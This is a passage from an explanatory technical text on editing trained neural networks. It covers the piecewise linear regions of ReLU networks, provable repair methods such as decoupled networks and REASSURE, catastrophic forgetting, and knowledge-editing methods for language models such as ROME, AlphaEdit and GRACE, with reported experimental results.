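Changing a weight into a neuron can alter both a test and a leaf in the tree. If we double neuron B's input weight, so that it computes ReLU(2x − 1), the right-hand rule also becomes 3x − 1, but it now applies from x = 0.5 instead of x = 1.

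In larger networks, more rules depend on each weight. A single layer of 64 neurons with two inputs, for example, has 2,081 regions. Each neuron's boundary is a line that the other 63 lines cut into 64 pieces, and each piece borders a different region on the side where the neuron is on. Changing that neuron's output weight therefore changes at least 64 rules. Wang and Ročková calculate how closely the rules are related in a network with two neurons and random weights. Their figures give a correlation of about 0.71 between the coefficients in the region where both neurons are on and those in a region where only one is on.

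### Why one rule can't change by itself

Suppose a new network has a different linear rule in one region but gives the same output as the old network everywhere else. Let d(x) be the new rule minus the old one. The difference between two linear rules is also linear, so d is linear throughout the region.

On any boundary that the region shares with a neighbour, d must be zero. The two networks give the same output just across the boundary, and neither of them can jump there. This boundary lies on a hyperplane w · x + b = 0, which is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two and a plane if there are three. A linear rule that is zero on a piece of a hyperplane has to be a multiple of the hyperplane's own formula:

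d(x) = λ(w · x + b).

If λ is not zero, d is zero only on this hyperplane. But if the region has a second boundary on a different hyperplane, d must be zero there too. In that case, λ must be zero, and the rule hasn't changed.

With one input, this means a straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere. The middle region of f has boundaries at 0 and 1, so its rule can't change alone. The proof doesn't depend on weights or layers, so adding neurons doesn't help as long as one linear rule still covers the whole region.

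A region with only one boundary is an exception. The right-hand region of f has its only boundary at x = 1. If we double neuron B's output weight, the rule there becomes 3x − 2, which still gives 1 at x = 1, and nothing to the left changes. With many inputs this exception is rare, because the region has to fill one whole side of a hyperplane. A region enclosed on all sides has at least one more boundary than there are inputs, so for images with 784 pixels it has at least 785.

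We could change several neighbouring regions together, but their new rules would have to agree at every boundary between them. Lee and Jaakkola showed that a later neuron's tests on two neighbouring branches differ by a multiple of the earlier neuron's sum. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (Huang, 2026) adds that this multiple is a product of the weights between the two neurons. Those weights also affect other boundaries, so adjusting the multiple for one boundary usually changes others.

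### Adding a bump

The proof leaves one way to make a local change, which is to cut the region into smaller ones. Suppose f should return 0.7 for x = 0.5, where it now returns 0.5. We can add three neurons to the network:

0.8 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 1.6 ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.8 ReLU(x − 0.75).

Their sum is zero up to 0.25, rises to 0.2 at x = 0.5 and falls back to zero at 0.75. It stays at zero after that because the three slopes cancel. The output at x = 0.5 is now 0.7, and the output below 0.25 and above 0.75 is unchanged. However, the middle region is now split into four, so the tree has six leaves instead of three.

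With two or more inputs, three neurons like these produce an endless ridge instead of a bump, so confining the change to a small area takes a second hidden layer.

### What the tree picture leaves out

Networks are hard to edit because the rules at the tree's leaves share weights and have to agree at the boundaries. The tree gives each leaf its own rule but doesn't show either constraint, so someone who knew only the tree would expect editing to be easy.

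We could avoid both by converting the network to a tree and using the edited tree in its place. But if the network has many inputs, editing one leaf would achieve very little. Hardly any two MNIST images share a region, so a new rule in one leaf would correct only one image and those extremely close to it. If the network misread a particular 7 as a 5, the edited tree would still misread similar 7s in other regions.

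Sharing weights lets a network apply what it has learned from one example to others. Training on inputs between 0 and 1 changes neuron A's weight and with it the output for x = 3, even if no example lies near 3. If every leaf had an independent rule, a leaf containing one MNIST image would have 785 coefficients to learn from that image. Sharing ensures only that one example affects the answers to others, and the effect can be harmful. Anyone who corrects a network wants the correction to apply to similar inputs and no others, but the same weights affect the outputs for both.

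### Separating the tests from the values

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents methods that guarantee the right output on chosen inputs. This is difficult mainly because each weight affects both where the regions lie and which rules apply in them. As we change a weight, the output for a given input follows one formula until the input falls in a different region, and then another. This makes repairing even a single layer NP-hard.

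Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the problem by making two copies of the network, which together they call a decoupled network. The first copy only determines which neurons are on. The second computes the values, and each of its neurons passes on its sum, even if negative, whenever the matching neuron in the first copy is on. Before any repair, both copies have the original weights, so the decoupled network gives the same output as the original.

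A repair changes one layer of the second copy. The regions stay where they were, and the output for any input depends linearly on the weights of that layer, so a requirement such as "the score for 7 must be higher than the score for 5" becomes a linear inequality in the weight changes. Linear programming then finds the smallest change that meets all the requirements, or proves that no change to that layer can meet them.

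Suppose the two-neuron network should return 0.7 for x = 0.5 but still return 3 for x = 2 and 5 for x = 3. The smallest repair of its first layer adds 0.2 to neuron A's bias and subtracts 0.2 from neuron B's. The middle rule becomes x + 0.2. For x > 1 the two changes cancel, so the rule is still 2x − 1. The output now jumps up by 0.2 at x = 0 and down by 0.2 at x = 1. Editing the middle leaf of the tree would have the same effect. The jumps are possible because a decoupled network doesn't have to be continuous.

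But the regions still share the second copy's weights. If we had not listed 2 and 3 among the requirements, the smallest repair would have changed only neuron A and raised the output by 0.2 for every x above 0.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can also repair infinitely many inputs at once, such as all the points on a line. The rule is linear within each region, so checking the corners of the part that needs repair is enough. This requires a list of the regions involved, which their program could compute only for lines and planes. The method can also repair single points in networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, where the second copy uses the tangent to the function at the first copy's sum.

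Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning, which means training the network further on the inputs it gets wrong. One test used 752 photographs of a kind that image classifiers often misjudge. The network SqueezeNet got 18.6% of them right. They corrected all 752 by changing a single layer, and this worked with seven of the ten layers they tried. The best of these repairs took eight minutes and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, while fine-tuning took more than an hour and reduced it by 13.4 to 15.4 points. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because they picked the best layer by its results on those same ordinary photographs.

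Another network classified clear digits well but got only about 20% of foggy ones right. The repair covered 100 lines, each running from a clear image to its foggy version, and guaranteed that the network would classify every image along those lines correctly. Accuracy rose by 46 percentage points on other foggy digits and fell by 5.9 on clear ones. Fine-tuning did better on both with one choice of settings (a rise of 60 points and a fall of 3.2), but it guaranteed nothing about the images between its samples. With another choice, accuracy on clear digits fell by 31.4 points.

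The third network advises pilots on how to turn to avoid a collision. After repairing ten flat slices of its input space, Sotoudeh and Thakur tested it on 5,466 other situations in which its advice had been unsafe and 5,466 in which its advice had been correct. The repair corrected 5,176 of the unsafe answers and made none of the correct ones wrong. Fine-tuning left slightly fewer unsafe answers, 216 instead of 290, but made 650 correct answers wrong.

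### Patching one region

A small change in the weights can change the outputs greatly. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) illustrates this with networks that Goldberger and colleagues had repaired by making minimal changes to the output layer. Correcting 25 inputs in this way reduced one network's accuracy on MNIST from 96.8% to 6.7%. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, therefore leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network for each faulty region.

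The patch has two parts. One is a linear correction p(x), which linear programming makes as small as possible while still fixing the output throughout the region. The other is a support network g(x), which equals 1 inside the region and falls steeply to 0 outside it. REASSURE combines them as

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K),

where K is at least as large as p(x) ever gets in either direction. Inside the region, g(x) is 1 and the two K terms cancel, which leaves exactly p(x). Where g(x) is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive number, so the patch adds nothing.

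For the two-neuron network, the smallest correction that raises the output at x = 0.5 to 0.7 is p(x) = 0.2 throughout the middle region. If g falls to zero over a distance of 0.1, the output changes only between −0.1 and 1.1. The middle rule becomes x + 0.2, as in the decoupled network, but short ramps replace that network's jumps. The two ramps are new regions, which raises the total from three to five.

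Fu and Li prove that REASSURE always finds a patch. If the ramps are steep enough, the patch can change only the repaired region and the regions touching it, and it doesn't make a correct neighbouring region incorrect. They leave the question of how steep the ramps must be for future work.

They compared the accuracy of several networks before and after repair:

| Repair | Before | REASSURE | Decoupled network | Fine-tuning |
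|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 misread MNIST digits | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| 87 regions of a collision-avoidance network | 97.9% | 97.8% | 85.6% | not tested |
| 50 photographs | 83.1% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 66.9% |

REASSURE did the least damage in all three tests, but the MNIST result shows that such a repair generalises little. The 100 misread digits came from the test set of 10,000 images, so correcting them accounts for the whole improvement in accuracy, which was exactly one percentage point. The figures for 10, 20 and 50 repaired digits fit the same pattern. The patches apparently helped no other images, as we would expect if almost every image has a region to itself. The repaired lines in Sotoudeh and Thakur's fog experiment did more damage to clear digits, but they also corrected thousands of other foggy ones.

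The patches also make the network larger. In the collision-avoidance network, which has three inputs, an average region needed only 3.28 of its 125 inequalities, and each patch added about 66 parameters. The 87 patches added about 5,700 parameters to a network that had around 3,000. Decoupling a network doubles its parameters, regardless of the number of repairs.

For photographs, patches that start from the pixels would have needed about 500 million new parameters, for a network that had about 60 million. Fu and Li started them from a late hidden layer instead, which needed about 500,000. Each of these patches applies to a small region of that layer's activations, but the images that produce those activations may not have similar pixels. This could help a repair carry over to other images with similar activations, but Fu and Li didn't test whether it does.

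### Later repair methods

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that avoids both the second copy and the patches. It changes the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and later ones, and requires every neuron to stay on or off as before at each input that needs repair. This restriction makes the problem a linear program again. It can also rule out repairs that would have worked but need a neuron to switch.

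The changes to the two biases in the decoupled example also satisfy these constraints. In an ordinary network, however, they move the boundaries too: neuron A now switches on at −0.2 and neuron B at 1.2. Each of the four ways to raise the output at x = 0.5 to 0.7 has a different side effect:

| Method | Inputs with a changed output | Jumps | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump of three neurons | 0.25 to 0.75 | none | 6 |
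| Decoupled network | 0 to 1 | at 0 and 1 | 3 |
| REASSURE, with ramps of width 0.1 | −0.1 to 1.1 | none | 5 |
| Same architecture, new biases | −0.2 to 1.2 | none | 3 |

Tao and colleagues report that their method is more efficient than both earlier ones, works on larger networks and generalises better.

Patching one region at a time can become impractical when a requirement covers a large set of inputs. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) makes this objection to REASSURE, since such a set may contain a huge number of activation patterns when there are many inputs. Its own patches use formal verification to make the network meet the whole requirement without working through the patterns. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) uses bounds on the network's output that are formulas in the new weights,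 and applies this method to image classifiers and to language models that judge whether a text is positive or negative.

Other work extends provable repair to transformers, which have no exact linear regions. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) presents a method that guarantees the correct classification of a chosen set of images. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) constrains a network's gradients instead of its outputs, and its tests include Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

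Many repairs change only the last layer, where the output depends linearly on the weights. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes such a repair for classifiers that treat similar people differently. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) applies one to the functions used to certify that a controller is safe.

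*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) deals with networks with one hidden layer and several outputs, each responsible for a different skill. One of its edits zeroes the weight from a neuron to a single output, which leaves the other outputs unchanged. A solver then has to prove, for whole regions of inputs, that the edit removed one skill and preserved another.

Limiting the change to a few weights doesn't make the search easy. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether changing at most k weights, with new values from a finite list, can make a network meet a requirement. The paper proves that this problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains all NP problems, and conjectures that it is among the hardest in that class.

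In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model edited the weights of small networks that make clinical decisions. It removed all 16 flaws it had detected, and 14 of the repairs made no correct decision wrong. A wider search, with about 20 million further requests per repair, found new errors in four of the repaired networks, at a rate of at most 38 per million requests. Some edits only shifted the biases of one to three neurons, which changed when those neurons switch on. Others turned existing neurons into detectors for the faulty cases, with weights of up to 20 million. A script given the broken rule also repaired every network, but it made correct decisions wrong in 6 of 18 networks, affecting 5,074 requests in one of them. Fine-tuning also repaired every network and took only 0.6 seconds per run.

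## What happens when new information is put into a trained network

A provable repair starts from a list of inputs and the outputs they should have. New information rarely comes in that form. If a language model must learn that a company has a new chief executive, the change should apply to every way of asking who the chief executive is and to questions that depend on the answer, such as where the company's chief executive went to school, but not to questions about other companies. Nobody can list all these texts in advance. Many regions use the same weights, so we should expect an update to disturb unrelated answers. We should also expect a purely local change to miss related ones. Both happen in experiments on language models.

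### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious way to teach a network something new is to fine-tune it on new examples. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error for those examples. The old examples don't affect this calculation unless the training data includes them.

The two-neuron network computes u·ReLU(x) + v·ReLU(x − 1), with u and v both equal to 1. If we want the output for x = 3 to be 6 instead of 5 and train only u and v, gradient descent raises them in the ratio 3 to 2, because neuron A returns 3 and neuron B returns 2 at that input. Training stops at about u = 1.23 and v = 1.15, where the output for x = 3 reaches 6. But this one new example also raises the output for every other positive input. For example, the output for x = 2 rises from 3 to 3.62, and the output for x = 0.5 rises from 0.5 to 0.62.

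If we also train on an old example, say x = 1 with output 1, then u has to stay at 1 and v ends up at 1.5, so outputs up to x = 1 don't change. Researchers call mixing in old examples "replay".

Catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989, occurs when training on new data destroys a network's earlier abilities. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) attribute it to all tasks sharing the trainable weights, as in the example above. They accept that replaying old data works but object that a model has to rehearse more and more of it as it learns.

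They measured the damage by training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, using a batch of 64 paraphrases for each fact. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% after LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Freezing the original weights doesn't protect the old answers because the added matrices act on every text, as Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*.

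### Writing one fact into one matrix

A more targeted approach is to find the weights that hold a particular fact and change only those. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for them with a method called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the original activation at one position in one layer. If this brought the right answer back, the activation evidently carried information about it.

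Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, the feed-forward blocks had a much larger effect than attention, peaking at 6.6 points compared with 1.6.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers work as a memory. The neurons of a block produce a key k, a list of activations that identifies the subject. The matrix W that follows them turns the key into a value, Wk, which holds facts about the subject. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes W so that the subject's key k\* produces this value:

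W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C records which combinations of neurons are active together in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. The change has rank one because it is a single column, Λ, times a single row. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\* · k) / (C⁻¹k\* · k\*).

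Without C, and if all keys have length 1, a subject whose key has a dot product of 0.3 with k\* receives 30% of the change meant for k\*'s subject. It receives none only if its key is perpendicular to k\*. Including C steers the change away from combinations that are common in ordinary text, which reduces the damage on average but can't remove it for every subject. A layer can have no more mutually perpendicular keys than it has neurons, and it handles far more subjects than that.

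On a standard test with 10,000 statements, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the desired answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. ROME inserts one fact at a time, while its successor MEMIT inserts many in one batch. Both are old for this field but are still common points of comparison. Newer methods include AlphaEdit, which only allows changes that leave the outputs for a sample of other keys unchanged. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses AlphaEdit as one of three representatives of current practice.

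### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where a model stores a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they compared how strong the tracing effect was in a layer with how well a ROME edit worked in the same layer.

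If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits should be more successful where tracing finds more information about the fact. In layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between edit success and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly less well when tracing found more. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

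These figures are less dramatic than they look, because ROME hardly ever failed. Its average success was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. That left little variation in success for the tracing effect to predict, and the choice of layer may explain so much of it mainly because edits to the last layer succeeded less often. But they found the same pattern with other editing methods and other measures of success.

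The high success rate is a problem for the original argument in any case. If ROME can overwrite a fact in almost any layer, a successful edit in layer 6 is no evidence that the model stored the fact there. Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so one block's output can outweigh another's. Causal tracing also placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 16 to 20, yet edits to those facts worked.

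Hase and colleagues then tried to restore the link by changing the task. In one version, the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, as in causal tracing. Tracing results were then related to editing success, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than following them. They conclude that a better understanding of how a model works may not always help people change it. This weakens a possible criticism of converted trees, because even if a tree fails to show the mechanism, someone who knew the mechanism wouldn't necessarily know which weights to edit.

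### Edited models in ordinary use

Researchers usually judge an edit by four measures. Reliability is the share of edited questions that the model answers with the new fact, and generalisation is the same share for paraphrases of those questions. Locality measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Portability measures whether the model also answers correctly about the consequences of the new fact. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France and mention it when asked for towers in Paris.

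Published scores for the first of these have often been close to perfect. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, traced much of this to how researchers ran the tests. Suppose the right answer has four tokens and the edited model gets only the first one wrong. Many tests supply the correct token after each step, whatever the model produced, so the remaining three may come out right and the edit scores 75%. In ordinary use, the model would continue from its own wrong token and probably get the rest wrong too. Many tests also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, so they miss any errors that follow. One edited model correctly gave the date "April 1st" but went on to claim that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

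Yang and colleagues collected 19,249 ordinary questions and edited a model only on those it had got wrong. They let the edited model write complete answers and had another language model judge them. With Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, compared with about 96% on the usual tests. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

These figures are for single edits, each made to the original model. After 1,000 edits in a row, ROME's success rate was 0.1% and MEMIT's was at most 0.2%. The average across six methods and three models was 9.3%, mostly because FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%. The other methods averaged about 3%. However, only 0.4% to 20% of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same after FT-M's edits.

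In a shorter test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 100 facts in five batches, and checked all the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well until they added later ones, and each new batch also worked less well than the one before. The loss of earlier edits is another case of catastrophic forgetting, this time caused by later edits.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose that an edit distorts a layer's activations most along the directions in which they normally vary least. The differences in spread between directions can be very large. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the largest spread is 128 million times the smallest. An edit that shifts the activations by the same amount in every direction is therefore negligible where the spread is large, but enormous relative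 to the normal signal where the spread is small. If successive edits shift the activations the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but the effect of the distortion depends on whether later layers use the weak directions, and Ren and colleagues don't assume that they do. As evidence, they report that larger distortions go with worse scores. The correlations range from −0.86 to −0.91 for ROME, but none is statistically significant for AlphaEdit. Both distortion and damage also tend to grow during a series of edits, so they would probably be correlated even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

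Their measurements of consequences are easier to interpret. After a long series of edits to the same Llama model, AlphaEdit scored 69.5% on the edited questions and 55.5% on paraphrases, but only 8.6% on consequences. The model could usually repeat a new fact but hardly ever reason with it. Models trained to reason step by step also sometimes produced the right next token after an edit, then went back to the old fact while reasoning.

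Later methods survive more edits than ROME, though not all on the same tests. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that LoRA's accuracy was close to zero after 50 to 100 edits of medical facts, while AlphaEdit's was still moderate after 100. RoSE, the method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), scored 67.3% after 20 edits of a Llama model and 59.2% after 40. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports sharp losses after 50 edits in models that also process images. At 250 edits, two methods that fine-tune the last language layer fell to nearly zero. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports much more favorable results, with its method scoring best of those compared after 10,000 edits. But it uses the customary editing measures, and the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that such scores may not carry over to ordinary use.

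A model can score well on all the usual measures and still be damaged. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, gave models a passage that contradicted something they had learned in training and measured how strongly they preferred one answer to the other. An unedited model favors the answer it learned in training on some facts and the passage's answer on others. After 1,000 edits with a cautious form of LoRA, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had exactly the same score as before on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but the spread of its preferences on unedited facts had shrunk by 36%. How serious this is depends on how well the original differences tracked the quality of the evidence.

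Anand also found that 1,000 edits reduced the MMLU score to chance in three of five combinations of model and editing method, even though every edit succeeded and the usual test of unrelated questions showed nothing wrong.

### Edits beside the weights

GRACE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids such damage by leaving the weights unchanged. It stores each edit as a pair. The key is the activation that the edited question produces in one layer, and the value is a replacement for that layer's output, trained to lead to the new answer. Each key also has a radius. If a later input produces an activation h with

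‖h − key‖ < radius,

GRACE uses the stored value. Otherwise the layer works as before.

This is much like adding a test and a leaf to a decision tree, and it resembles the patches that REASSURE adds to a faulty region. The match with a tree isn't perfect, because the new region is a ball instead of a polytope and the remaining layers still process the stored value. But an edit affects only the inputs that pass its test, which is the main advantage of a tree.

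In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, GRACE left every answer to the unrelated questions unchanged after 1,000 edits in all three models, but it got only about 2% of the edited questions right. The figure was just as low after a single edit, so the number of edits was not the reason. When a Llama 3 model received exactly the edited question, and the test cut its answer off at the right length, GRACE scored over 99%. Putting a general instruction before the question lowered this to 3.6%, presumably because the instruction moved the activation out of the ball. A larger radius would cover more rewordings of the question, but also more questions about other things.

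Ren and colleagues compared GRACE with methods that change the weights, and with a simple retrieval method called SCR. SCR keeps the new facts as text, looks up those that seem relevant to a question and puts them into the prompt. The model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. In each cell, the first number is the score in per cent after one edit and the second is the score after a series of edits:

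| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0, then 1.0 | 42.0, then 0 | 3.0, then 0 | 18.0, then 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0, then 46.0 | 24.0, then 35.0 | 13.5, then 8.0 | 8.9, then 7.6 |
| GRACE | 31.0, then 38.0 | 3.0, then 3.0 | 15.5, then 15.5 | 4.0, then 4.0 |
| SCR | 85.0, then 90.0 | 84.0, then 90.0 | 15.5, then 15.5 | 41.9, then 45.3 |

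The column for unrelated questions should measure how many answers stay the same, but then the unedited model would score 100, not 15.5. The column seems to show how many answers are correct, so 15.5 is the score an edit should preserve.

Among the methods that don't use retrieval, the table shows a trade-off between extending an edit to related questions and preserving unrelated answers. A single ROME edit carried over to paraphrases and some consequences but spoiled most of the unrelated answers. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers but did no better than an unedited model on paraphrases and consequences. A very local edit has both of these effects because it applies only to inputs very close to the original one. AlphaEdit falls between ROME and GRACE.

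### Choosing which memory to train

Lin and colleagues propose sparse memory fine-tuning, which changes weights in a way that affects few inputs. The method requires a model with a memory layer. In their experiments, this layer replaced one feed-forward block with a pool of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer picks the slots whose keys best match the token's current numbers and adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches. Only about 33,000 of the layer's value parameters are active at a time, compared with all 50 million parameters in an ordinary block.

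Training every slot that a new fact uses still caused forgetting, because some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots by a formula from document search, known as TF-IDF:

(share of this batch's accesses that go to the slot) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1)).

Here B is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. If B is 1,000, a slot that receives 10% of the accesses but is used in every background batch scores 0.1 × log 1 = 0. A slot that receives 4% and is used in only 9 background batches scores 0.04 × log 100.1, or about 0.18. The method trains the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

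The new method lowered the NaturalQuestions score by 11% when the model learned the same 1,000 trivia facts, compared with 89% and 71% for the other two methods, and the model learned the facts at least as well. In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles. Ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA could match the new method on questions about the articles, but they caused more forgetting. The new method used a different optimiser from the other two, but Lin and colleagues say that it also caused less forgetting when all three used the same one.

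This partly resembles the decoupled networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur use for provable repair. Training changes only the values, not the keys or the earlier layers, so any given text still selects the same slots as before. This is like changing the contents of a tree's leaves while keeping its tests. But many texts can share a slot, and each token combines several slots, so changing a slot affects more texts than changing one of GRACE's stored values. This probably helps with rewordings, since the model learned from statements and then had to answer questions. Lin and colleagues did not test whether the model could also draw conclusions from the new facts.

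Most existing models have no memory layer. Goyal and colleagues replaced three feed-forward blocks in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with memory layers, then trained the new layers until the model worked again. Ordinary fine-tuning made this model worse at school mathematics, while sparse updates let it learn new facts with little forgetting. The best way to choose slots depended on the data. TF-IDF preserved more when the model learned trivia facts, while an alternative that compares each slot's use with its normal use did better on another set of questions. The model is tiny by current standards, and replacing parts of a large one would take much more computation.

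### A tree that people can edit

None of these methods lets a person see the rule that an edit changes. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces and tests CoExplain, a program that shows users these rules for small networks. CoExplain distils a network into an approximate decision tree with single-feature splits. The user can then rewrite the tree, and CoExplain turns the new tree back into a network.

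This second step follows fixed rules. Take the rent tree from the beginning, with its three estimates as the classes "low" (700 euros), "middle" (900) and "high" (1,300). Each test becomes two neurons in the first layer. One returns 1 if the test is true and 0 otherwise, and the other does the reverse. A path with two conditions p and q becomes

ReLU(p + q − 1),

which is 1 only if both conditions hold. If several paths lead to the same class, the last layer adds them up and caps the sum at 1. For the flat of 80 square metres, 2 kilometres from the centre, "above 60" and "within 5 kilometres" are both 1, so "high" gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the other two classes get 0.

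The conversion is exact as long as the first layer's outputs jump from 0 to 1. Gradient descent can't train a jump, so CoExplain replaces it with a sigmoid. Near a threshold, the network's result can differ from the tree's. For a flat of 60.5 square metres, 4.5 kilometres out, the sigmoids for "above 60" and "within 5 kilometres" both return 0.62. The path to "high" gets 0.62 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.24, and the path to "low" gets 0.38. The network would therefore output "low", although the tree gives "high". Steeper sigmoids would make such cases rarer.

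The sigmoids let the program improve the user's rules. In the cautious mode, it trains only the thresholds. In the other mode, it trains all the weights, including those of spare neurons that start at zero, and then distils a new tree. Users can set how closely the new tree should match their own in predictions and shape. A penalty based on the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other keeps their shapes similar.

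Chen and colleagues based this design on sessions with 14 people, who preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones but struggled to choose thresholds. They then tested CoExplain with 43 people from a university, aged 19 to 30. Fifteen could only read the tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 used CoExplain. The tasks were to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from four or five attributes, such as age and cholesterol.

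For each task, participants first saw a guideline rule based on different data from the network's training data, so that what they knew would conflict with what the network did. They then guessed the network's prediction for each of 20 cases, once without the tree and once with it.

| | Reading only | Editing by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, incomes (without tree, with tree) | 66.6%, 77.1% | 80.6%, 87.5% | 81.4%, 91.9% |
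| Correct guesses, house prices | 61.6%, 61.9% | 82.5%, 89.6% | 80.6%, 87.6% |
| Correct guesses, heart disease | 60.5%, 74.4% | 89.2%, 92.8% | 84.4%, 93.9% |
| Network's accuracy on its original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Network's accuracy on data that fit the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to turn the tree into the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing steps | none | 14.1 | 9.0 |
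| Editing time in minutes | none | 7.2 | 3.4 |

People who could edit the tree were much better at predicting the network, and they also felt that they understood it better. CoExplain roughly halved the editing time, and its users accepted about 90% of the changes it suggested. (The overall effect of the three interfaces on accuracy with guideline data was not statistically significant, although the averages differ a lot.)

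The study shows that people without technical training can use a tree to put their knowledge into a small network, with some loss of accuracy on the original data. It is not evidence that editing helped people understand a given network, because the editors were guessing the predictions of a network that followed rules they had just written. One editor said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The readers, in contrast, had to predict a network that conflicted with the guideline they had just learned.

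Editing also took less time than fine-tuning. On the heart disease task, Chen and colleagues simulated a person who labels cases according to the guideline and trains the network on them. Fine-tuning needed 148 labelled cases to match CoExplain, or about 16 minutes at 6.6 seconds per case, while editing took 3.4 minutes.

CoExplain works because its inputs already have names that people understand, and because a small tree captures almost everything the network does. The distilled trees agreed with their networks on about 97% of cases. This close agreement matters even more for changing the network than for reading it, because CoExplain builds the new network from the edited tree, and any behavior the tree leaves out is lost unless further training restores it. Little is lost in a network with five attributes, but a language model rebuilt from a tree of this size would lose nearly everything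 it can do.

The trees in the study had at most 16 leaves and four levels of tests, so that participants could follow them, and the networks had about 150 neurons. Chen and colleagues calculate that a tree with ten levels could need 20,460 neurons, too many for a person to handle, though easy for a computer. When inputs have no named attributes, they suggest extracting some first, as they do with heart traces by having a program measure quantities such as the duration of a heartbeat's phases. For larger models, they suggest dividing the network into modules that people could edit separately. Using this method on a language model would require a list of concepts that its answers depend on and a way to write changes to those concepts back into the existing weights. The results for ROME and its successors show that writing such changes into the weights is hard.

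### New information without new weights

Companies mostly avoid the problem by not changing a model's weights after deployment. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the publication Transformer, describes how new information reaches the model as text instead. Users can put it in the prompt, which in some models can hold one to two million tokens. Programs can also search the web or a database and add what they find, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is normally reading notes that a program saved from earlier conversations.

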